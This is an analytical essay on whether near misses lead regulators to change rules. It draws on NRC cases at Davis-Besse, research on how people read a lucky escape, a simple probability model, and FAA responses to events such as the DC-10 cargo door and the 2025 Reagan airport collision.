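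According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the NRC had listed the event in a routine monthly report to all plants. After the accident, the utility at Three Mile Island sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to warn it, but the court ruled that the NRC was free to decide how much information to send out. Devanney wants the NRC abolished, but his account still shows how little a formal notice can achieve. The public learned of the manufacturer's internal analyses only when newspapers reported them in the summer of 1979, too late for the event to have any influence separate from the accident's.

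### Davis-Besse, 2002: a hole in the reactor head

Twenty-five years later, the same plant, Davis-Besse, had a very different near miss. Several American reactors had developed cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel, and the NRC had told owners to look for them. NIRS (2002), a report by an anti-nuclear group, quotes an NRC staff assessment that Davis-Besse was probably not meeting current regulations and that one of its three safety barriers was probably degraded. The NRC nonetheless agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

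In early March, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the head. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the carbon steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel lining was left where 165 mm of carbon steel should have covered it. The lining was designed to prevent corrosion, not to hold the reactor's pressure by itself.

The owner, FirstEnergy, concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. The leak had left plenty of signs. In 1999, workers had to clean deposits off the building's air coolers nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. A report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head that the NRC's resident inspector had seen in 2000. The NRC had expanded its resident inspector programme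 after Three Mile Island, but the programme did not help in this case.

This time the NRC acted quickly. On 13 March 2002, it issued a letter with requirements for FirstEnergy, including getting the NRC's approval before restarting the plant (NRC 2002). Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. In February 2003, the NRC ordered owners of all pressurized-water reactors, the type used at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, to inspect their reactor heads on a fixed schedule. It moved these requirements into its general regulations in 2008. An internal task force also recommended better training in corrosion inspection and closer review of how seriously plant owners took safety.

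The order covered many plants that seemed to be in much better condition. Unlike in 1977, the evidence was a hole that anyone could understand from a photograph. The NRC was probably also embarrassed, because it had let the plant keep running a few months earlier despite its staff's doubts.

### How the NRC scores a close call

The NRC has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to compare events like these since 1979. Plant owners must report certain failures, and a contractor screens out about 85 percent of the reports. For the rest, analysts start with a computer model of the plant that gives the probability of failure for each important piece of equipment. They change the model to match what went wrong and calculate how likely it was that the remaining safeguards would also fail. Because the corrosion at Davis-Besse never caused an emergency, its score measures how much the faults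 raised the probability of core damage.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) for the 2002 discovery covers the year before the hole was found. The most dangerous possibility was that the weakened head would burst and leave a large opening. Cooling water would then pour onto the floor of the building and collect in a sump, from which pumps would return it to the core. But Davis-Besse also had loose debris and unsuitable paint in the building, which could have clogged the sump. The analysts therefore estimated three probabilities:

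| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The head bursts and leaves a large opening within the year | 0.03 |
| Debris clogs the sump | 0.2 |
| The sump does not recover in time | 0.8 |

Multiplying them gives

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048,

or nearly 5 in 1,000. Smaller breaks and other failures bring the total to about 6 in 1,000. In a normal year, the model puts the chance of a large break at only 5 in a million, so the corrosion raised it about 6,000 times.

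The total is very uncertain. The analysts relied on expert judgement about how the cavity had grown, and the result was especially sensitive to their assumptions about the sump. It ranged from around 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10, depending on the assumptions. Even the low end is well above the threshold of 1 in 1,000 for a significant precursor.

### Does scoring make the regulator act?

The score for Davis-Besse cannot have caused the NRC's response, because the analysts finished it in January 2005, nearly two years after the order to other plants. The NRC has quicker methods for deciding what to do about a particular plant. Within several days of an event, its analysts can roughly estimate the risk, which helps determine how large an inspection to carry out. When inspectors find a mistake by a plant's owner, they also grade it by the risk it added, from green for very low through white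 and yellow to red. The damaged head at Davis-Besse received a red grade. These grades can lead to more inspections whether or not the public has heard of the event.

The precursor programme mostly identifies events that inspectors have already graded. According to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), owners filed 165 event reports in 2024 and the programme identified ten precursors. Eight came from inspection findings graded above green, one of them still preliminary. The programme itself found the other two, both at the South Texas plant. The NRC must tell Congress about significant precursors, which could put pressure on the agency, but the last one was Davis-Besse in 2002.

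Scoring can also miss what matters most about an event. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 1 in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor, so none of the fifteen on the NRC's list from 1977 and 1978 scored lower. Had the programme existed then, staff working down the list by score would have reached the best warning of Three Mile Island near the end. The score measures how close one core came to damage, but not how many other crews had learned to make the same mistake, which gave this event most of its value as a warning.

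A high risk score does not guarantee a new rule either. In March 1978, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California cut off the main water supply to the steam generators. False readings then misled the operators, and the steam generators boiled dry. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at 30 percent, higher than for any other event since 1972 except Browns Ferry. Few people have heard of Rancho Seco, and it led to no rule comparable to the fire rule. Because the NRC did not have this estimate in 1978, the case is evidence only about the effect of closeness to an accident, not the effect of scoring.

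Some obscure events have helped to produce binding rules. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem 1 plant in New Jersey failed twice within a few days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Engineers had argued for more than a decade about how to prepare for such a failure, and in 1984 the NRC issued a rule that required backup equipment. Salem's score was 5 in 1,000, but the two failures would probably have worried the regulator even without a score.

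Precursors may have more influence as a group than individually. Between 1977 and 1981, five plants on the NRC's list lost some or all of their outside power and then had an emergency generator fail. None of these was a focusing event, but together they showed that what looked like bad luck at one plant was a common problem across the industry. In 1988, the NRC issued a rule on station blackouts, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its emergency generators. The five events were probably only part of the reason, because earlier risk studies had also identified blackouts as a danger.

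## Why do people and organisations often read a near miss as reassurance?

In the 1977 close call at Davis-Besse, the operators stopped a leak in time. The engineers who studied it could have concluded that crews could cope or that the next crew might fail. Experiments suggest that people tend to take the reassuring view when a near miss causes no damage. This may partly explain why so many near misses lead to no rule change, though feeling safer after one isn't always a mistake.

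### How people judge a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Because luck partly determined whether the mission ended in a near miss or a failure, a rater judging only the quality of the decisions should have rated those two similarly.

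Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with only 20 people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found the bias. They also changed the design so that each person judged only one outcome, good or bad, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were looking for. In the near-miss experiment, people still judged by the outcome when something had visibly gone wrong along the way, and a manager who is rated well after a lucky escape has little reason to change anything.

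Dillon and Tinsley then studied what people do after a near miss. In a computer task, students ran a Mars rover day by day for payoffs and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, everyone read the same data about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. This made them more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that those students' "felt" risk had fallen, meaning the sense of danger that comes from association and memory. They considered whether the students had simply learned from earlier rovers' survival that the wheels might be tougher than the data suggested, but found that the students had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone can correctly repeat that a drive has a certain chance of wrecking the rover and still feel that it will probably be fine.

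This conclusion is reasonable but not certain. People who have just read a probability may repeat it when asked, even if they no longer fully believe it, so some of the apparent change in feeling could be a change in belief.

### Resilient and vulnerable readings

The same near miss can also alarm people. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss resilient if people take the escape as evidence that the system can withstand the hazard, and vulnerable if they take it as evidence that the system nearly failed. Many events, including Three Mile Island, support both interpretations.

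*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The study covered decisions about whether to evacuate a house before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to manage deep-water oil drilling. Participants ranged from people with little knowledge of the hazard to people with expertise in it.

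Expertise does not seem to protect people much from reading a near miss as reassurance. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, dealt with flooding and hurricanes. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after a near miss. This matters for regulation because professionals are nearly always the first to hear of a near miss at a reactor or an airport.

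Advocates of a new rule need to do more than describe a near miss in more frightening terms, because this vulnerable wording has a limited effect. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an American association of workplace health specialists, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near miss at all. The wording therefore removes the false comfort but does not make people more careful than they were to begin with. Tinsley and colleagues write that it encourages "more mitigation", which is true only in comparison with the resilient reading. If AIHA is right, an agency that learns of a near miss and reads it correctly may end up no keener to act than it was before.

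Dillon also argues that visible harm makes people think of vulnerability, even if the harm is small compared with what could have happened. This may be one reason Three Mile Island affected people so differently from the 2013 near miss at Reagan airport. The damage to the reactor made it hard to see the accident as evidence of safety, whereas the jet and the helicopter flew away intact. The experiments can't show how much this mattered, because the two events also differed in how many people heard about them and how many felt threatened.

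### Reactions to real near misses

In most of these experiments, people read about a hazard and said what they would do. Studies of people who lived through a close call have had more mixed results.

*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared how residents saw the risk of fire, and what they planned to do about it, before and after a fire narrowly missed them. Afterwards, they thought the risk was lower, as the experiments would predict, but they were also more inclined to take each of nine precautions. The fire may have reminded them of jobs they had been putting off, or they may have thought the risk had fallen because there was less left to burn.

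Hurricanes provide another exception. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that this needless evacuation did not persuade people to stay at home when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They concluded that the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions.

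A survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, suggests the opposite of the experiments. About a quarter of the students (106) had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Most of these rated the risks of farm work as higher, with the share ranging from 78 percent for livestock to 91 percent for general risks to themselves. This is weak evidence that close calls make people see more risk, because students who do more dangerous jobs would have more close calls and would also be right to see more danger. A close call with a bull is probably also hard to mistake for a success, which may help explain why the survey differs from the experiments.

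These studies don't refute the experiments, but they suggest that the reassuring effect is strongest when people learn about a near miss second-hand and nothing about it is frightening. Officials usually learn about near misses second-hand, from a report.

### Which near misses did airlines learn from?

Airlines are useful for studying learning because they now have too few accidents to learn much from but record many smaller events. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a regression suited to counts of rare events, with a separate baseline for each airline. This compares each airline mainly with its own record in other years, so a consistently safer carrier would not distort the result.

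Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after near misses without a clear warning. Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss when people recognised the type of event and knew it had caused accidents before. For example, airlines heeded fires on board and ice on the wings, but paid less attention when an aircraft rolled when it should have been stationary, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016).

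The airlines' priorities could be sensible, because staff have limited time and a kind of event that has never caused an accident may be less dangerous than a fire. But this policy can't catch a new kind of accident before it happens. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If so, other industries probably overlook even more of them.

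It can be hard to tell what a near miss means, even with good data. Georgetown describes a month of surveillance at four airports when no two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Times within three seconds of a collision | Interactions between aircraft | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
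| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's close calls mean that it runs a greater risk than Minneapolis or that its controllers and pilots are more skilled at keeping aircraft close together. The question is good, but Atlanta is an odd example. Georgetown gives its rate as 31 percent higher than that of Minneapolis, but the rate calculated from the counts is about 11 percent lower. Memphis would be a better example because its rate is more than three times that of Minneapolis, though that rate is based on only five events in one month. These figures alone are not enough to show whether Memphis needed new rules.

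### Getting used to the warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each safe return made it easier for engineers and managers to treat some damage as normal, and the accepted standard shifted a long way without anyone deciding to change it. Engineers Ireland uses the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 to illustrate both normalisation of deviance and outcome bias. Foam broke off during launch and damaged the wing, and hot gas entered it on the way back to Earth. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches.

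An organisation can only misread a near miss if someone has noticed and reported it. According to ScienceBlog, research by Madsen found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. Few people were reporting near misses when *Columbia* flew. Hospitals have a similar problem. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33 percent of 349 nurses correctly identified a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one.

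Organisations can correct for some of this. An LSE Blogs review of Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes how airlines use rules that make it easier to admit errors, and how their investigators use rules of thumb to decide what a brief lapse might mean. According to Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), the US Defense Department is also looking for better ways to report near misses, hoping to find precursors that they share with accidents.

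Such histories don't show how often a near miss leads to disaster. Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That may well be true, but the share of near misses that lead to disaster could still be small. If a thousand similar events came to nothing, the people who ignored the last one before the disaster were less foolish than they seem.

### Can it be rational to feel safer?

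A simple model shows when a near miss should reassure us. Suppose hazards, such as stuck valves or storms, occur L times a year on average, and each becomes a disaster with probability p. The expected number of disasters a year is then L × p. We are unsure of both numbers, so a near miss can change our estimate of either.

Start with someone who knows little about the rate. A gamma distribution, Gamma(1, 10 years), describes this person's beliefs about L. It amounts to having seen one hazard in ten years, and its average is 1/10. For p, this person uses the distribution Beta(1,1), which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has an average of 1/2. If L and p are independent, the expected number of disasters is

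1/10 × 1/2 = 0.05 a year,

or one every twenty years.

Now a year passes in which one hazard arrives and does no harm. The evidence about the rate becomes two hazards in eleven years, so the average of L rises to 2/11. The harmless outcome lowers the average of p from 1/2 to 1/3. The new estimate is

2/11 × 1/3 ≈ 0.061 a year.

The near miss has raised the expected number of disasters by about a fifth. Each hazard now seems less likely to end badly, but hazards also seem more common, which more than offsets this.

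Someone else starts with the same averages but knows the rate well, as if from ten hazards in a hundred years. This is Gamma(10, 100 years). One more hazard hardly changes the estimated rate, but the harmless outcome lowers p as much as before:

11/101 × 1/3 ≈ 0.036 a year.

The same near miss now lowers the expected number of disasters by more than a quarter. Both people reasoned correctly, but they disagree because one learned a lot about how often the hazard occurs and the other learned mainly that it can pass without harm.

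The result also depends on how much we know about p. Suppose the rate is uncertain, but we have good evidence, equivalent to twenty earlier outcomes, that about half of all hazards become disasters. The table adds this case and shows the effect of a year without any hazard.

| Knowledge beforehand | Starting estimate | After a year with no hazard | After a year with one near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
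| Little about L or p | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Much about L, little about p | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Little about L, much about p | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.087 |

These numbers follow a simple rule. Let a be the number of hazards behind our belief about the rate, and let n be the number of outcomes behind our belief about p, where Beta(1,1) counts as two outcomes, one of each kind. If we ignore the small effect of the passing year, a near miss raises the estimate when a is smaller than n. A near miss should therefore worry us when we know less about how often a hazard arises than about how it ends.

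A near miss from a hurricane on a well-studied coast can reasonably reassure people. Residents know roughly how often storms come but may not know whether their own house would flood, so a storm that leaves it dry is evidence that it might not. A new type of failure at a reactor is more worrying because nobody has a long record of it. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) found a related pattern using a statistical model of workplace risk. On a project with many recent safe observations, a single near miss sharply raised the estimated risk. On another project with several near misses, each one changed the estimate less than the one before.

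A long run of near misses is harder to interpret. If the person who knows little about L and p sees one near miss every year, the estimate rises to about 0.063 after two years, then falls, and is back at 0.05 after eight. It falls because years are passing without a disaster, which does little to excuse the managers who grew used to foam strikes. Eight near misses in a single year would raise the estimate to about 0.082, so the number of near misses means little without the length of time over which they happened.

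The model also counts an escape as one harmless outcome and ignores how it came about, which is much of what makes a near miss useful. If investigators find that a disaster was avoided only because a reactor happened to be running at 9 percent power, as at Davis-Besse in 1977, what they learn about p should outweigh the good outcome. The NRC's precursor scores reflect this, since the core's survival does little to lower them.

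This is also why the model doesn't justify most of the reassurance in the experiments. Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data, and the near-miss group took more risks without clearly changing its estimate of the odds. A homeowner who feels safer after a hurricane that didn't flood their home may be reasoning well, but a manager who feels safer despite knowing that luck saved the mission probably isn't.

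### Do these findings apply to regulators?

All of this evidence concerns individuals making their own decisions or organisations managing their own operations. NASA is a government agency, but the staff who took part in the experiments run missions and do not write rules for other organisations. A legislature or regulator might react differently.

Regulators have different incentives from the companies they oversee. An airline that takes a near miss seriously has to pay for the remedy, whereas a regulator can make others pay and may be blamed for a disaster it could have prevented. This should make the regulator readier to see vulnerability. However, an agency that admits a near miss was serious may also have to admit that its own rules or inspections failed. The NRC could hardly avoid this after the discovery at Davis-Besse in 2002, but after a less visible event an agency might prefer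 to believe that its safeguards had worked.

Public decisions also involve people, such as a plant's owner and its opponents, who have reasons to interpret the same event in opposite ways. Dillon notes that researchers don't yet know which interpretation prevails when people who disagree make a decision together.

A regulator may not need to believe that the danger has grown in order to act. The residents who escaped the wildfire thought their risk was lower but still planned more precautions. Similarly, officials who have wanted a rule for years could use a near miss to get it passed, even if they learned almost nothing new from the event.

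## Do near misses in aviation change the rules?

The FAA often orders changes to aircraft after incidents that hurt nobody, and few people outside the industry notice. In its best-known failures, the FAA ordered no changes after a near miss, and a similar event later killed people.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 was climbing over Windsor, Ontario, when its rear cargo door came open. The air in the hold rushed out, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke the floor. Control cables ran beneath the floor, and its collapse disrupted the flight controls, according to the NTSB's *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1972). The plane had only 67 people aboard and some of the controls still worked, so the crew managed to land at Detroit, and nobody died.

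Ground staff could force the door's handle shut even when the lock pins were not fully in place. According to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, the NTSB asked for a handle that would not close unless the pins were fully in place, and for a floor that could survive a sudden loss of pressure in the hold.

The FAA could have required both with an airworthiness directive, an order that everyone who operates a type of aircraft must obey. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the FAA's western regional office had begun the process of issuing one when the agency's head, John Shaffer, intervened. He and the president of the McDonnell Douglas division that built the plane agreed that the company would handle the problem through service bulletins, which are advice that airlines can legally ignore.

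At least one engineer thought the DC-10 had landed safely at Detroit by luck. Fifteen days after the incident, Dan Applegate of Convair, which built the fuselage for McDonnell Douglas, wrote a memo predicting that DC-10 cargo doors would come open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His managers did not pass the warning on, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes.

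On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, from the French accident investigators (BEA), reports that the plane's radar echo split in two about ten minutes later. One echo was the cargo door. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. The official report, which a blog reproduces as *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), found that the Windsor incident had already made all the risks evident but no effective correction had followed.

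The FAA issued a directive on the door on 6 March 1974 (NTSB, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29*, 1974), three days after the Paris crash. It had issued none in the almost 21 months between Windsor and Paris.

A directive in 1972 would probably have prevented the crash. But FAA inspectors enforcing it could have trusted the factory's records, which listed the changes to the Turkish plane's door as complete although workers had not made all of them.

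### The helicopters at Reagan airport

The 2013 near miss at Reagan airport was one of thousands of encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters there. After the 2025 collision, investigators counted these encounters using several databases. The first two counts below come from the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), and the others from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026).

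| Event near the airport | Period | Number | Who had the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA |
| The same, less than 1,500 feet and 200 feet | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 | FAA |
| Aeroplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on either of two charted routes | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 | FAA |
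| Cockpit alarms telling pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 – March 2025 | About 15 a month | FAA and a data-sharing programme with airlines |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and the same programme |

Two of the counts are 85 by coincidence. The airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings during the period covered by the first two counts. That is about one encounter for every 62 flights by the looser definition and one for every 11,000 by the stricter one.

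The chance of a collision is hard to estimate from these figures because so many encounters had ended harmlessly. The chart of helicopter routes was clearer evidence of danger. It allowed helicopters to fly along the east bank of the Potomac at up to 200 feet. At that height, a helicopter would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal approach to runway 33, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed farther over the river. Only about 4 percent of arrivals used this runway, so the route could seem safe most of the time. FAA instructions required a review of such charts every year, but the agency could not give the NTSB a record of any review for Washington.

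The FAA had most of the data, but little of it reached the people flying. The Army took no part in the data-sharing programme and did not ask the FAA for its figures. PSA, the airline whose jet was in the collision, belonged to the programme but could not see the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft had come. Helicopter crews often didn't know they had set off alarms in airliner cockpits. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures without waiting for a rule.

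The FAA also had software that picked out risky events for its staff to review. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 events around the airport, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a regulation. But controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye, so a helicopter could come very close to a jet without breaking any rule. The agency had no equivalent of the NRC's precursor scores, or even a standard definition of "too close".

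Some controllers at the airport had understood the danger. After 2013, their working group proposed moving the route. It also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where collisions were more likely, but the FAA refused because its specifications used that word only for places on the ground.

KTVZ quotes Homendy's complaint that "for years, no one listened". This is a little unfair to the controllers, who had noticed the problem and tried to fix it, but it reasonably describes the managers above them. The NTSB's investigation summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

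The counts are less damning because we don't know how unusual they were. Investigators compiled them because there had been a crash, and other airports may have had similar numbers without a crash. The FAA later studied other airports with charted helicopter routes and found hazards there too.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

The FAA responded very differently when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon on 5 January 2024. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken it out during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The plane returned to Portland. A few people had minor injuries, but nobody died.

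The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with an emergency directive. Later that month, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 of its MAX jets a month. FAA auditors spent six weeks examining Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, and found many apparent breaches of quality-control rules.

The FAA has since relaxed the production cap, raising it to 42 planes a month in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, Boeing completed an FAA review that cleared the way for 47 a month, AviationPros reported. *737 MAX*, from the trade site AirInsight, reports that the FAA had already dropped the fixed cap in March 2026 and now judges Boeing by its performance. Even if so, the FAA still had considerable influence over production, because Boeing waited for the May review before moving to the higher rate.

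These orders were binding, but they applied mainly to one manufacturer and one type of aircraft, and the FAA could withdraw them. The cap was also less of a burden than it seems. According to Fortune, Boeing's output in 2024 fell well below the limit.

The door plug failure does not prove that an event without deaths is enough by itself to make the FAA act, because two earlier crashes of 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people. Other countries had grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and Congress had investigated both the agency and Boeing. By 2024, the FAA had strong reasons not to give Boeing the benefit of the doubt. The hole in the plane, like the hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse, was also hard to see as reassuring.

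### The runway close calls of 2023

The runway close calls of early 2023 are a better test, because US airlines had gone without a major fatal crash since 2009. In January, a jet at New York's JFK airport had to abandon its takeoff when another crossed the runway ahead of it. In February, a controller in Austin, Texas, cleared a FedEx cargo plane to land in fog on a runway from which a Southwest Airlines jet was about to take off. The FedEx crew saw the other plane and climbed away, but the two came within 200 feet of each other.

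These events and several others received a lot of attention. The FAA held a safety summit in March 2023, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on close calls that November. Neither created a legal duty. The binding change came in May 2024, when Congress passed the FAA Reauthorization Act, which required the FAA to bring equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground to more large and medium-sized airports.

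The Act also required airliners to have cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. Older recorders kept only two hours, and crews who landed safely often flew on or left the power running until the recording was overwritten. Investigators lost recordings this way from several of the 2023 close calls and from the Alaska Airlines flight. This is one of the clearest examples of near misses changing a statute, although the NTSB had already asked for longer recordings in 2018, after losing evidence from earlier incidents.

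Congress has to renew the FAA's legal authority every few years, and the previous law had run out in 2023, so the close calls did not cause the Act itself. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Overwhelmingly Approves FAA Reauthorization Act* describes a five-year law that covered consumer protection and the aviation workforce as well as safety. Supporters of the runway provisions therefore only had to get them into a bill that was almost certain to pass.

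The same Act let airlines add five daily round trips at Reagan airport. Senators from Virginia and Maryland objected, citing a runway close call there a few weeks earlier. The NTSB later named rising traffic as a contributing factor in the 2025 collision, though this does not mean the extra flights caused it.

Runway safety was still unresolved two years later. Ryan (2026), in *Senate Hearing Focuses On ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that a Senate hearing in June 2026 again discussed runway surveillance.

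### How rules change without public alarm

Most harmless incidents in aviation reach the regulator through routine reporting rather than a summit or a hearing. Manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, and airlines must report many mechanical problems. The NTSB also recommends changes, which the FAA must respond to but can reject.

When the fault is in the aircraft, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply. It can do this even if no one has died, as long as an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, but it can skip this step in an emergency. It issues several hundred directives in a typical year, for problems such as cracked parts and faulty software.

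The DC-10 door directive shows how closely the FAA can control a design once it decides to. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), the order applied to every DC-10, and the agency had already amended it four times.

The FAA still has to decide that a condition is unsafe before it issues a binding directive. In February 2021, the main cargo door of a Boeing 757 freighter opened at 5,000 feet, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA responded with a bulletin that recommended testing the door, according to Flying's *FAA Advises Boeing 757 Freighter Operators to Evaluate Cargo Doors*. It did not think the problem met the test for a directive. That may have been right, since one faulty door does not prove that the design is faulty.

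The larger gap is that airworthiness directives apply only to aircraft and their parts, so they cannot move a helicopter route or change how many aircraft a controller handles. For the route at Reagan airport, the nearest routine safeguard was the annual chart review, which the FAA may never have carried out. The limited reach of directives is probably a better explanation than carelessness for why the FAA could act on a faulty part within days but left a dangerous route in place for years.

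### A reporting system that began with a crash

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew thought the controller's clearance for the approach allowed them to descend at once to the lowest altitude shown for that stage, although there was high ground ahead.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots. There was no regular way for the warning to reach TWA.

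The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

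ASRS made near misses easier to report, but it did not require anyone to act on them. According to Homendy, ASRS was one of the databases that held reports of close calls near Reagan airport. An FAA safety manager told investigators that the staff who reviewed flagged events did not normally search voluntary reports. The FAA therefore had the warnings but did not connect them, fifty years after the 1974 case in which the warning had stayed inside one airline.

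### What changed after the 2025 collision?

The FAA restricted helicopters around Reagan airport immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB published urgent recommendations, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of route from its charts. It also stopped using two of the airport's runways during the few helicopter flights it still allowed nearby. The NTSB judged that this went further than its recommendations. Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* reports that the FAA also reduced the rate of arrivals and increased staffing in the control tower. Funk (2026), in the Associated Press article *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported that controllers may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

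National rules on equipment have taken much longer. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out. A companion system, ADS-B In, receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. In an NTSB simulation of the collision, an ADS-B In system first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than their actual alert.

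Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended making ADS-B In mandatory, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). It repeated the recommendation after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, killing six people. In November 2024, two months before the collision in Washington, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. At the NTSB's 2025 hearing, the FAA said it now supported a requirement, but it has not issued one.

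Congress has also been slow, although hardly anyone there opposed the general idea:

- The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, on 17 December 2025, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert* (2025), from an association of airport executives.
- The House rejected it on 24 February 2026. AAAE's *Airport Alert* (2026) gives the vote as 264 to 133 under a procedure that needed two thirds, which put the bill one vote short.
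- The House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 to 10 on 14 April. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026), it set a deadline of 31 December 2031 for the equipment.
- On 17 November, two leading senators announced a deal on the rules for civilian aircraft. Funk reports that the provisions for the military were still unsettled.

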